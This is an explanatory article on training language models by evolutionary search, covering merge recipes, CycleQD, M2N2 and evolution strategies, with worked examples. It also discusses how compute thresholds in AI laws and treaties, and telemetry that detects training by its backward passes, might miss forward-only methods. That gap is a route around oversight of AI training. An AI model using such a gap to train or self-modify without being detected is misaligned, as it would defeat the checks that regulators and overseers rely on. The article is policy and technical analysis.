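# Training AI models by evolutionary search instead of backpropagation, and how limits on AI training would treat it

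## What does it mean to change a model's weights without backpropagation?

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its weights (or parameters) are the adjustable numbers in that chain that determine what the network does. Training is the search for good weights. Almost all AI developers train models by backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the network's error and therefore how each weight should change. Evolutionary methods skip that calculation. Instead, the developer makes many variants of a model, scores each one on a task, and moves the model towards the variants that scored well.

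The idea dates from the 1970s, but for a long time researchers applied it mostly to networks with at most a few million weights. Since 2024 they have used it on language models with billions. This matters to governments because training without backpropagation has features of both ordinary training and the use of a finished model. Laws on advanced AI and proposed treaties put duties on training but mostly leave the use of finished models alone.

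### A network with two weights

A very small network might have one input and two weights. It multiplies the input by the first weight, then multiplies the result by the second. If the input is 2 and the weights are 3 and 0.5, the first step gives 6 and the second gives 3. Computing an output from an input in this way is called a forward pass. In a real network, each unit adds up many weighted inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (Sze, Chen and colleagues, 2017) puts the typical number of layers at five to more than a thousand.

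Suppose the correct output is 5. The network is off by 2, and squaring that gives an error of 4. Machine-learning researchers call this number the loss.

The backward pass starts from the error and works towards the input. As the output rises, the squared gap changes at a rate of 2 × (3 − 5) = −4, so a slightly larger output would mean a smaller error. The second weight multiplies 6, so its rate is −4 × 6 = −24. For the first weight, the calculation carries the −4 back through the second weight, −4 × 0.5 = −2, and then multiplies by the input, −2 × 2 = −4. The pair (−4, −24) is the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the error would change if that weight increased slightly.

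The developer subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. With a multiple of 0.01, the weights become 3.04 and 0.74, the output rises to about 4.5, and the error drops from 4 to about 0.25. Training a large model means repeating this step over an enormous number of examples.

### What a backward pass costs

At each layer, the backward pass computes the rate at which the error changes with each of that layer's weights, and it carries the error signal back to the layer before. Each of these steps takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass through the same layer, so a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass.

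The toy network has a lower ratio than that, three multiplications to two, because nothing comes before its first weight. Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio*, an analysis from a research group that studies trends in AI computing, describes the same pattern in larger networks, where the ratio is one to one for the first layer and two to one for every later layer. In a deep network, the first layer is a small part of the total, so the overall ratio is close to two to one. It can vary between one to one and three to one. It is highest when a developer processes few examples at a time, because updating the weights then makes up more of the arithmetic. Epoch AI checked the theory against counts from an Nvidia profiling tool. The tool miscounted some operations, but the measured ratios broadly agreed with the theory.

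Regulators usually count training computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A forward pass takes two FLOP per weight for each token (a word or a fragment of one), a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass adds four. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, gives the total for a layer of n weights as 2n + 2n + 2n = 6n. Training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, two thirds of them in the backward passes.

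The share shrinks if the developer freezes part of the model, because frozen weights need no rates. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) works this out for a language model whose last layer is frozen. In that layer, the backward pass only carries the signal through, which takes as much compute as the forward pass.

Backpropagation also takes memory. Computing the −24 above required the 6 from the forward pass, and a real training run must keep such intermediate results for every layer until the backward pass reaches them. Sze and colleagues note that training differs from ordinary use in needing this storage and more precise numbers. They also observe that the forward and backward passes are very similar in form. Both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so it is hard to tell from a single multiplication which kind of pass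 it belongs to.

### Pretraining, post-training and inference

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns broad general knowledge from billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Post-training covers all later changes to the weights, such as fine-tuning the model on examples from one field or using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Inference is the ordinary use of the finished model. The model produces an answer token by token through forward passes, without changing its weights.

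Post-training already involves a lot of inference. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning for language models as a loop. The model generates answers to a batch of prompts, an automatic checker or another model assesses them, and a training step then changes the weights. In GRPO, a widely used method of this kind, the model generates several answers to each prompt, and each answer is judged against the rest of its group. Only the training step needs a backward pass. Generation takes most of the time because the model produces each answer one token at a time. A data centre running reinforcement learning therefore spends much of its time on the same work it would do to serve paying customers.

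### Search on scores

Now go back to the two-weight network and forbid the backward pass. The developer can still make variants, for instance by moving each weight up or down by 0.1, and run each variant forward:

| First weight | Second weight | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.6 | 3.72 | 1.64 |
| 2.9 | 0.6 | 3.48 | 2.31 |
| 3.1 | 0.4 | 2.48 | 6.35 |
| 2.9 | 0.4 | 2.32 | 7.18 |

Both variants with a larger second weight scored higher than both variants with a smaller one, and a larger first weight helped a little. The gradient pointed the same way, but here the developer learned this by comparing the scores from four forward passes. The developer could keep the best variant and start again from there, or combine the good ones.

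The drawback is that each variant gets only one score, while a backward pass computes a separate number for every weight. Four variants are enough to test two weights up and down, but nobody can test billions of weights this way. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) reports that researchers generally thought the problem intractable at that size. Two methods get around this, and they differ in what they let the search adjust.

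One way is to search over very few numbers. Model merging combines the weights or layers of several existing models, called parents, into one model, and a merge recipe sets how much of each parent goes into each part. People used to choose recipes largely by intuition, but *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), by Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, showed that a search can choose them instead. A recipe may have only a few dozen settings, but some have more. *Hyper-ES* (2026) describes a merge search over 960 settings that tries about 24 merged models in each round. Such a search can only produce mixtures of the parents, which have already been trained, almost always by backpropagation.

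An evolution strategy (ES) changes the weights directly. It makes copies of the model, adds different random noise to all the weights in each copy, scores the copies, and moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well. Qiu and colleagues did this with language models of up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 noisy copies per round. That population (the set of variants in one round) is about as small as the one in the *Hyper-ES* merge search, but the ES adjusts millions of times as many numbers.

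Researchers call these methods gradient-free or zeroth-order. The term "gradient-free" can mislead, because an ES update does approximate a gradient. It has no backward pass to calculate one, so it averages over random variants instead, as *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains.

One reason to give up the richer information that backpropagation provides is to save memory, because forward passes alone leave no intermediate results to store. Another is that the score can be any number the developer can compute. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) concerns training models to judge their own knowledge. The score depends on how a model's answer to one question fits with its answer to a second question, about whether it knows the first. Standard gradient training treats the two questions as independent inputs, which the paper gives as the main obstacle to using it, while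 an ES needs only the combined score.

### Training and inference under compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of eight proposals for international agreements, describes it as the amount of computation above which a violation becomes possible.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents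 a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²² FLOP. The 10-billion-weight model in the example above, at 6 × 10²² FLOP, would need approval.

These rules mostly don't cover inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European threshold, a revoked American order and Britain's emerging code, and found that none of them places an obligation on inference. This is partly deliberate. Scher and colleagues want the treaty to stop the development of more dangerous systems while letting people keep the benefits of existing AI. It also partly reflects a choice to start with what seems manageable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on large pretraining runs because, it argues, people understand the dangers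 of advanced AI too poorly to specify a finer target. It concedes that substantial danger will probably come from post-training or from inference on existing models.

A rule like this works only if someone can tell training from inference, and the draft treaty's monitoring of AI chips starts with that distinction. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to recognise training from readings such as a chip's power draw and temperature. They regard "is this chip training?" as the fundamental question for governance. Part of their argument is that a backward pass takes about twice the FLOP of a forward pass, so it uses more energy, and an operator trying to disguise the work cannot avoid this. This argument assumes that training includes a backward pass.

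Score-based search does not fit the presumption:

| Activity | Forward passes | Backward passes | New weights at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Yes | No | No |
| Pretraining and post-training by backpropagation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search over merge settings | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Yes |

The operations of an evolution strategy look much like inference, because chips load a model, generate text and pass the text on for scoring. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes a method that uses batches like those in which companies process many customer requests together. It gives each item in the batch its own noisy variant of the model without slowing text generation. Judged by its result, though, an evolution strategy is training, because the developer ends up with different weights and, if the search went well, a more capable model.

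A limit that defines training by its backward passes might therefore miss these methods. If the limit does cover them, regulators still have to decide how to count their computation, which is almost entirely forward passes, most of them through variants that the developer then discards.

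## How does evolutionary search find a good merge of existing models?

The simplest way to merge models is to average their weights, and the recipes that an evolutionary search tunes build on that.

### Averaging weights

Two models with the same architecture have the same number of weights in the same arrangement, so a developer can average them weight by weight. If a weight is 0.8 in one model and 0.2 in the other, an even average makes it 0.5. To favor one model, the developer can use a single mixing setting λ, between 0 and 1, for billions of weights at once. Each merged weight is then λ times the first model's weight plus (1 − λ) times the second's, so λ = 0.75 makes the weight in this example 0.65.

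Averaging usually fails if the two models have nothing in common. For example, suppose networks A and B each have one input, two units in the middle and one output. In network A, the first unit multiplies the input by 4 and passes it to the output with a weight of 1, while the second unit's weights are zero. Network B is identical except that the two units are swapped. Both networks give the same output for every input, and they turn an input of 1 into 4. In their average, each unit multiplies the input by 2 and passes it to the output with a weight of 0.5, so an input of 1 gives 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, half of what the original networks give.

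In any network, the order of units within a layer is arbitrary in this way. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), a survey by two researchers at Tencent, gives this as the reason why averaging independently trained networks typically ruins them. Fine-tuning avoids the problem because it starts from a finished model and changes the weights relatively little, so each unit keeps its role. According to the survey, the error of an even average exceeds the mean error of its two parents by at most (L/8) × d², where d is the distance between the parents' weights and L measures how sharply the error can curve. Models that have stayed close to a common ancestor are close to each other, which keeps d small.

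### Task vectors, TIES and DARE

If the models were fine-tuned from the same base model, a developer can merge the changes that fine-tuning made. A fine-tuned model's task vector is its weights minus those of the base model. For example, if training on mathematics raises a weight from 0.5 to 0.7, that weight's entry in the task vector is +0.2. To merge several models, the developer multiplies each task vector by its own scaling factor and adds the results to the base model's weights. The scaling factors don't have to add up to 1, so a merge can amplify the changes as well as blend them.

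Task vectors can interfere with each other. Suppose three parents changed the same weight by +0.4, +0.3 and −0.1. A plain average gives +0.2, which is less than either of the two positive changes. To deal with this, the TIES rule sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, picks the sign with the larger total for each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign. Here the result is +0.35.

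DARE sets a random share p of the changes in each task vector to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps the overall size of the change about the same. If it drops 90% of the changes, it multiplies the others by ten. The share it keeps is called the density. Akiba and colleagues used DARE and TIES together, which leaves a density and a mixing weight to choose for each parent.

### CMA-ES

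Most merging work since then has used the same search algorithm, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), or compared other methods with it. Although it is an evolution strategy, in merging it normally varies the recipe randomly, not the model's weights.

If a recipe has two settings, every possible recipe is a point on a map. CMA-ES starts with a bell curve over the map, highest at an initial guess. It draws several points from the curve, and the developer builds the merged model for each point and scores it. The algorithm ranks the points, shifts the centre of the curve towards the best ones and draws again.

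It also changes the shape of the curve. For example, a larger share of the Japanese model may help only if the share of the mathematics model rises too. Good recipes then lie along a diagonal, and the curve stretches in that direction, so more of the next draws fall where good recipes are likely. If the centre keeps moving the same way, the curve widens and the steps get longer, and the curve narrows near a good recipe.

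CMA-ES keeps track of the shape by storing a number for every pair of settings. Six settings need a table of 36 numbers, but 7 billion weights would need about 5 × 10¹⁹. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) says the computation grows with the cube of the number of settings. CMA-ES can therefore tune a merge recipe, but not a large model's individual weights.

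### Searching over mixtures of weights

Sakana AI released its method in March 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in January 2025. In the main experiment, Sakana tried to create a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. The parents were Shisa Gamma, a Japanese model, and two English mathematics models, WizardMath and Abel. All three have 7 billion weights and are derived from Mistral 7B.

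Akiba and colleagues call mixing the weights a search in parameter space. The method allows separate settings for every layer, or about 200 numbers for these three parents. The extra settings brought no notable improvement, which they attribute to the small amount of scoring data. Their reported model uses the simplest version, which has one density and one mixing weight for each whole parent, or six settings in all.

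The search started every setting at 0.5 with a spread of 1/6. It tested 4 + 3 ln(n) merged models per round, rounded down, where n is the number of settings. With six settings, that gives nine models per round. The search ran for 1,000 trials, or about 110 rounds. In each trial, one merged model answered 1,069 problems, and its score was the share it got right. An answer counted only if the final number was correct and the reasoning was in Japanese. The whole search generated about a million answers and made no backward pass.

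The scoring problems were separate from the test problems. The test was the Japanese part of MGSM, a translation of the first 250 problems in the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. For scoring, the researchers translated the other 1,069 problems in that test set. They had first tried the GSM8K training problems, but the scores were inaccurate because the mathematics models had already trained on them.

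The best recipe gave the three parents similar mixing weights that added up to nearly 2, so it amplified the parents' changes. It also kept a much larger share of the changes from the Japanese model than from the other two, probably because the Japanese model had moved further from Mistral. Its developers had trained it on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text before fine-tuning, and DARE tends to do damage when it drops changes from such a heavily trained model.

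### Searching over the order of layers

The other method leaves the parent models' weights unchanged and searches for a path through their layers. A token might pass through the first ten layers of one model, then a layer of the other, then return to the first. Akiba and colleagues call this merging in data-flow space. The later discussion of definitions covers whether this legally counts as changing a model's weights.

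Two parent models with 32 layers each have 64 layers in total. If each of 60 steps could use any one of these layers or none, there would be 65⁶⁰ possible paths, or about 10¹⁰⁹. In early tests, repeating or shuffling layers often harmed the model, so the researchers restricted the search. They listed the first parent's layers in order, then the second's, and used three copies of this list in a row, for 192 slots. The search only switches each slot on or off, which still leaves about 6 × 10⁵⁷ combinations.

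When a layer follows one it was not trained with, its inputs differ in kind from those it had in training. The search therefore also tunes scaling values, which multiply the signal as it passes from one layer to another. Removing these values from a finished merge lowered performance by more than 20%. The search ran for 100 rounds of 128 candidates. Scores on the last 200 scoring problems determined which version to keep, and scores on the rest guided the search.

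The two methods also work in sequence. The researchers first merged all three parents in parameter space, then searched for a path through the layers of the merged model and the Japanese model.

### Results on Japanese mathematics and images

| Model | Weights (billions) | Japanese mathematics (%) | General Japanese (average of nine tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, the common ancestor | 7 | 2.0 | 55.7 |
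| Shisa Gamma | 7 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 7 | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 7 | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Parameter-space merge of all three | 7 | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Data-flow merge of Abel and Shisa Gamma | 10 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both methods in sequence | 10 | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The parameter-space merge solved 55 more of the 250 problems than its best parent, far more than chance would explain. It narrowly beat GPT-3.5 (50.4%) but not GPT-4 (78.8%). Sakana AI released it as EvoLLM-JP. A second version used a freely licensed mathematics model in place of WizardMath, whose licence allowed only research use. It scored 52.4%, so the result did not depend on one particular parent.

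The advantage of the combined method is less certain, because it amounts to eight problems. For the data-flow merges, Akiba and colleagues also tried every combination of parents and reported the best scores, which somewhat inflates those figures.

EvoLLM-JP also scored 4.4 points higher than Shisa Gamma on average across nine tests of general Japanese ability. One of the nine is Japanese mathematics, and without it the lead shrinks to about 2.5 points.

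Most of the gain came from the search, not from merging itself. With the same three parents and standard settings, TIES alone scored 4.4% and DARE with TIES scored 35.2%. The researchers also fine-tuned each parent by backpropagation on the same 1,069 problems. The best of these models scored 43.2%, but its general Japanese score dropped to 55.9. This comparison favours the search somewhat, because a thousand examples is very little for fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would have been with one model trained on all the data behind the three parents, but the parents' developers had not published that data.

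The same approach also worked for answering questions about images. The researchers merged Shisa Gamma with the language part of LLaVA 1.6, an English model that takes images as input, and left its image-processing part unchanged. They measured how far the answers overlapped with reference answers, giving zero to most answers that weren't in Japanese. On 500 Japanese questions, LLaVA scored 14.3, the parameter-space merge 19.7 and the combined merge 20.4. On 50 harder questions about Japanese scenes and objects, the combined merge scored 47.6, below the parameter-space merge's 51.2 but above LLaVA's 41.1. As before, the researchers scored candidate merges during the search on different questions from those in the tests.

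### CycleQD and M2N2

These searches looked for the single best recipe for merging a fixed set of parent models. Sakana AI's next two methods kept a collection of models and used successful merges as parents for further merges.

Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*, wanted one model that could write code, operate a computer system and query databases. They fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3 8B, one per skill, to serve as the first parents. CycleQD builds on quality diversity, an approach that looks for many good solutions of different kinds. Sakana AI's *Population-based Model Merging via Quality Diversity* compares it to a school that develops talents in science, sport and the humanities.

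CycleQD sorts models into a grid by their scores in two of three skills, and each cell holds only the model with the best score in the third. In each generation, the algorithm merges two models from the grid, and the new model takes a cell if it beats the model already there. The skill that decides the winner changes every generation. After 1,200 generations, the researchers merged the top model for each skill into a single final model.

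Repeated merging can only produce mixtures of the original three models, so CycleQD also mutates each child. It breaks the child's task vector down into its main components and strengthens or weakens each by a random amount. In tests, the average score was 51.7% with this method, 49.4% without mutation and 48.5% with plain random noise.

The final model averaged 52.4% over the three skills, compared with 47.0% for a model fine-tuned on all the data at once and 46.9% for a CMA-ES merge of the same parents. Another evolutionary algorithm, which optimises several scores together, reached 51.6%, so much of the improvement over CMA-ES may come from treating the three skills as separate goals. On databases, the final model scored 38.2%, below the specialist parent's 42.4%.

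Earlier methods relied on people to choose which groups of weights share a mixing setting. M2N2, the method of Abrantes and colleagues, removes that choice. It picks two models, a random point in their list of weights and a random ratio. It mixes the models in that ratio before the point and in the reverse ratio after it. Merged models can be merged again, so the number of boundaries between differently mixed parts grows over time.

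Two further rules keep the collection varied. The models that solve a training example share a limited amount of credit for it, so a model gains more from solving examples that few others can. When the algorithm picks a partner for a model, it favours one that does well on the examples the first model does badly on.

The researchers tested M2N2 on a mathematics model and a model for shopping on websites, both descended from Llama 2 7B:

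| Model | Mathematics (%) | Web shopping (score) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics parent | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Web-shopping parent | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| CMA-ES merge, one setting per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| M2N2 merge | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

M2N2 had the best average by a wide margin, but the merged model lost almost half of its parent's mathematical ability. A developer who needed only one of the skills would be better off using the parent model.

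### Public tools and the results of 2026

Two widely used open-source packages, mergekit and Optuna Hub, soon adopted evolutionary merging, according to Sakana AI (2024). Hobbyists still used it less than ordinary merging. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that evolutionary merges are absent from public leaderboards and suggests that scoring so many candidates takes more computing power than most people who merge models have. It offers MERGE³, a search that needs less computing power. MERGE³ was used to combine a mathematics model with models of three languages, and the results scored 10–20% higher than standard merges in each language.

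The highest score from an evolutionary merge in 2026 was achieved by a model with 27 billion weights, described in *Darwin Family* (2026). *Darwin Family* reports that the model answered 86.9% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and ranked sixth among 1,252 models in April 2026. The paper presents this as evidence that reorganising existing weights can recover and improve frontier-level reasoning without gradient-based training.

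The parent model, Qwen3.5-27B, already scored 85.5%, according to the developers' model card, *Darwin-27B-Opus* (2026). The test has 198 questions, so the merge answered about three more correctly, a difference that could easily be chance. In a separate post about Darwin-27B-Opus, the developers describe a CMA-ES search over 14 settings that took about two hours on one chip. The search scored its candidates on tests of Korean knowledge, so it did not tune the recipe to the science questions directly. The developers also say they loaded no data, which can only mean training data, because the search used the Korean questions.

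Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoGM*, improved the search by training two small networks on the recipes it had already tried. One learned to turn poor recipes into good ones, and the other learned to do the reverse. The first network then proposed new recipes. EvoGM merged ten fine-tuned versions of a 1.5-billion-weight model and beat CMA-ES on seven of eight tests. On GSM8K, the merged model scored 43.4%, against 32.5% for the best single parent. The search uses ordinary training only for the two small networks, not for the language model.

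### Overfitting to the scoring data

A search that tries hundreds of recipes on the same questions may select one that happens to suit those questions. The risk is smaller than in fine-tuning, because a few settings cannot memorise many answers, but it does not disappear. Jiang and colleagues published results both for the questions that guided the search (usually 200) and for the test questions (usually 1,000). The gains over the base model, in percentage points, were:

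| Test | Gain on scoring questions | Gain on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 24.0 | 27.9 |
| NLGraph (problems about networks) | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 15.8 | 1.7 |

The large gains in mathematics and network problems carried over in full. On MMLU-Pro, nearly all of the apparent gain disappeared, and the merge scored slightly below the best single parent. A developer who published only the scores from the search would have reported a large false improvement on MMLU-Pro.

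Public leaderboards make this worse, because everyone can see the tests. Akiba and colleagues discuss an experiment called Automerger, which repeatedly merged two random models from the top 20 of a leaderboard. They predicted that the merged models would overfit the leaderboard's tests.

### What the parents must supply

Nearly all of these language-model merges combine models with a common ancestor, but a common ancestor alone does not guarantee a good merge. Kuroki and colleagues merged pairs of image models that shared a base but specialised in different kinds of picture. The more similar the parents were, the more of their ability the merge kept (correlation 0.83). The best pair kept 97% of its parents' performance on average, and the worst kept 62%. Abrantes and colleagues add that merging becomes impractical when long training has made a model very different from its base, and that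 there is not yet a standard way to measure whether two models are compatible.

Data-flow merging should be less strict about which models it can combine, since it never averages weights and could in principle join unrelated models. However, the published experiments used parents with a shared ancestor, and Akiba and colleagues found that their scaling values no longer helped if one parent had been fine-tuned for much longer.

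The choice of parent models also matters, although a few poor ones do little harm. Adding four irrelevant models to the Japanese experiment, including one for German and one for biomedicine, lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 48.4%. Adding eight lowered it to 40.8%.

The parents must already have the abilities that the merge combines. WizardMath scored only 18.4% on the Japanese problems but 83.2% on GSM8K in English. It could do the mathematics but could not reliably read the problems and reason about them in Japanese. On some of the problems that the data-flow merge newly solved, the mathematics parent had reasoned correctly but answered in English. The merge solved some problems that none of its parents could, but the model did not have to learn arithmetic or Japanese during the search. When Akiba and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13-billion-weight models based on Llama 2, the mathematics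 parent was weaker and the best score was only 34.0%. They attribute the lower score to the parents. They also report that merged models inherit their parents' faults and sometimes give incoherent answers.

The parents acquired those abilities through backpropagation. Sakana AI describes its models as made "without the need for any gradient-based training", which is true of the search but not of the parents' training. Mistral had pretrained their common ancestor, and other teams had fine-tuned its descendants. The paper estimates that the Japanese-language training alone may have taken more than 10,000 GPU-hours. CycleQD's researchers trained the specialist parents themselves, so their project included backpropagation from the start.

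In one small exception, Abrantes and colleagues also started M2N2 from random networks and used merges and random noise to evolve a classifier for handwritten digits, without any backpropagation. It matched the accuracy of CMA-ES applied directly to the weights. But the classifier has only 19,210 weights, and the researchers left random noise out of their language-model experiments because they considered it ineffective on large models.

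Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging to Evolution*, took the opposite view of noise and used it to improve a merge. They prove that if the mixing weights are not negative and add up to 1, a plain weighted merge always lies between its parents, however good the search. EvoLLM-JP escaped that condition by amplifying its parents, but it still contained only changes already present in them. Their method, MERGEvolve, merges fine-tuned versions of a 2-billion-weight model and then runs an evolution strategy on the result, with ten noisy copies in each of ten rounds. The final model can contain changes found in none of the parents. It performed competitively with the leading merging methods, but starting from a good merge was critical.

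## How do evolution strategies turn scores into weight updates?

An evolution strategy (ES) needs only one pretrained model and changes all of its weights, whereas a merge search needs several compatible parent models and usually tunes a few settings. In September 2025, Qiu and colleagues published the version that drew attention to ES for language models, and they revised the paper in February 2026.

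### One round of the algorithm

The developer first picks a task that a program can score. One of the main test tasks was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The model receives a few numbers, such as 100, 50, 6 and 3, and must combine them to reach a target, such as 950. One solution is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Every round of training has the same five steps:

1. For each of 30 copies of the model, draw one random number per weight from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These numbers are the copy's noise.
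2. Multiply the noise by 0.001 and add it to the copy's weights.
3. Let each copy answer training problems, and record its average score.
4. Normalise the scores: subtract the mean of the 30 scores from each one and divide by their standard deviation.
5. Multiply each copy's noise by its normalised score, average the 30 results, and add a small multiple of that average to the original weights.

The next round starts from the new weights, with new noise. On Countdown, the training ran for 500 rounds. In symbols, the update is:

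θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ

The sign Σ stands for the sum over all copies, from n = 1 to n = N.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value on Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| θₜ | All the model's weights after round t | 0.5 to 8 billion numbers |
| N | Population, the number of noisy copies per round | 30 |
| εₙ | Noise of copy n | One number per weight |
| σ | Noise scale, which multiplies εₙ before scoring | 0.001 |
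| Rₙ | Score of copy n, with weights θₜ₋₁ + σεₙ | Depends on the answers |
| Zₙ | Normalised score, (Rₙ − mean) / standard deviation | Mostly between −2 and 2 |
| α | Learning rate, which sets the size of the update | 0.0005 |

The update moves the weights towards the noise of copies that scored above average, which have a positive Z, and away from the noise of copies that scored below average, which have a negative Z. Bad copies are therefore as informative as good ones, and the update can work even if no copy beats the original model, as long as the scores differ. With these settings, one round changes a typical weight by about 0.0001, a tenth of the noise added to the copies.

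### Fitting the copies into memory

A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The noise for one copy is just as large, so storing it for 30 copies would take another 480 gigabytes. Qiu and colleagues store random seeds instead. A seed is the starting number for the fixed calculation that produces a computer's random numbers, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. The program can therefore delete the noise and regenerate it when needed.

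The program also saves memory by changing the model's weights in place instead of keeping an original next to each noisy copy. It generates noise for one layer at a time and adds it directly to that layer's weights. After scoring the noisy model, it restarts the random number generator from the same seed, produces the same noise again and subtracts it. Apart from the model itself, this takes only enough memory for one layer's noise. The program applies the update the same way, seed by seed and layer by layer.

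Several chips can split the work of a round. Each holds a copy of the model, tests different seeds and reports the scores. The seeds and scores determine the update, so they could serve as a compact record of it for an inspector.

As a shortcut, the program restarts the random number generator from the same seed at every layer. The layers of a copy therefore receive partly the same noise, which makes the noise less random than the formula assumes. This made no significant difference in preliminary experiments.

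The copies answer by greedy decoding, which means they always choose the most probable token. A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. Without that randomness, a copy gives the same answer every time, so any difference between two copies' scores comes from their weights.

The researchers left out several refinements from earlier evolution strategies to keep the algorithm simple. One is mirrored sampling, which tests each noise pattern together with its exact opposite. Another replaces the scores with their ranks, so a single extreme score cannot dominate the update.

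### Why the weighted noise points uphill

Many scores have no useful gradient. Suppose a model has a single weight and passes a test if that weight is above 0. The model fails at −0.1 and still fails at −0.09, so the slope of the score is zero there and the gradient doesn't show that a larger weight would help.

The average score of many noisy copies rises smoothly where the score itself jumps. With a noise scale of 0.1, about 16% of the copies pass if the original weight is −0.1, 31% if it is −0.05, and half if it is 0. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to blurring a picture.

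The gradient of the average can be written using scores alone. Let J(θ) be the average of R(θ + σε) over all possible noise ε. Every possible set of weights x contributes its score R(x) to this average, in proportion to how often the noise lands on x. If the developer moves the centre θ, the score at x stays the same, and only the frequency of landing there changes. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, that frequency grows at a relative rate of (x − θ)/σ² as the centre moves. Since x = θ + σε, this rate equals ε/σ. Multiplying each score by its rate and averaging gives:

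∇J(θ) = (1/σ) × average of R(θ + σε) × ε

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient. The right-hand side contains no derivative of R, so the developer can estimate it for any kind of score by drawing noise, scoring the copies and averaging.

Apart from the normalisation, this is the update in step 5. Step 5 omits the factor 1/σ because Qiu and colleagues fold it into the learning rate. Subtracting the mean score is harmless because the noise averages to zero, so a constant added to every score cancels out on average. Dividing by the standard deviation changes only the length of the step.

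### A worked example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both currently 0, and its score is −[(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 2)²]. The best possible weights are (1, 2), but the developer can only see scores. At (0, 0) the score is −5. The developer tests four copies with a noise scale of 0.1:

| Noise | Weights of the copy | Score | Score × first noise | Score × second noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
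| (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) | −4.42 | −4.42 | −4.42 |
| (1, −1) | (0.1, −0.1) | −5.22 | −5.22 | 5.22 |
| (−1, 1) | (−0.1, 0.1) | −4.82 | 4.82 | −4.82 |
| (−1, −1) | (−0.1, −0.1) | −5.62 | 5.62 | 5.62 |
| Sum | | | 0.80 | 1.60 |

Dividing the sums by N × σ = 4 × 0.1 gives the estimate (2, 4). The true gradient is (−2(w₁ − 1), −2(w₂ − 2)), which at (0, 0) is also (2, 4).

After normalisation, the four copies' scores are 1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and −1.34. The average of the weighted noise becomes (0.45, 0.89), which is shorter than before but points in the same direction.

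The match is exact for two reasons. First, the four noise patterns balance each other perfectly, unlike random noise. If the developer had tested only (1, 1) and its opposite, the estimate would have been (6, 6). That still points uphill, but not in the steepest direction, because an update can only combine the directions that the copies tried.

Second, the score's shape is convenient because averaging over the noise doesn't change its slopes. The four scores average −5.02, which is 0.02 below the −5 at the centre, and this gap is the same wherever the centre is. With other scores, averaging can change the slopes.

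### From the 1970s to billions of weights

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies in Germany to optimise technical systems and computer models, and published books on them in 1973 and 1977. In 1992, James Spall described a closely related way to estimate a gradient by changing all the parameters at once. The older finite-difference method changes one parameter at a time, so a model with 8 billion weights would need at least 8 billion trials per update.

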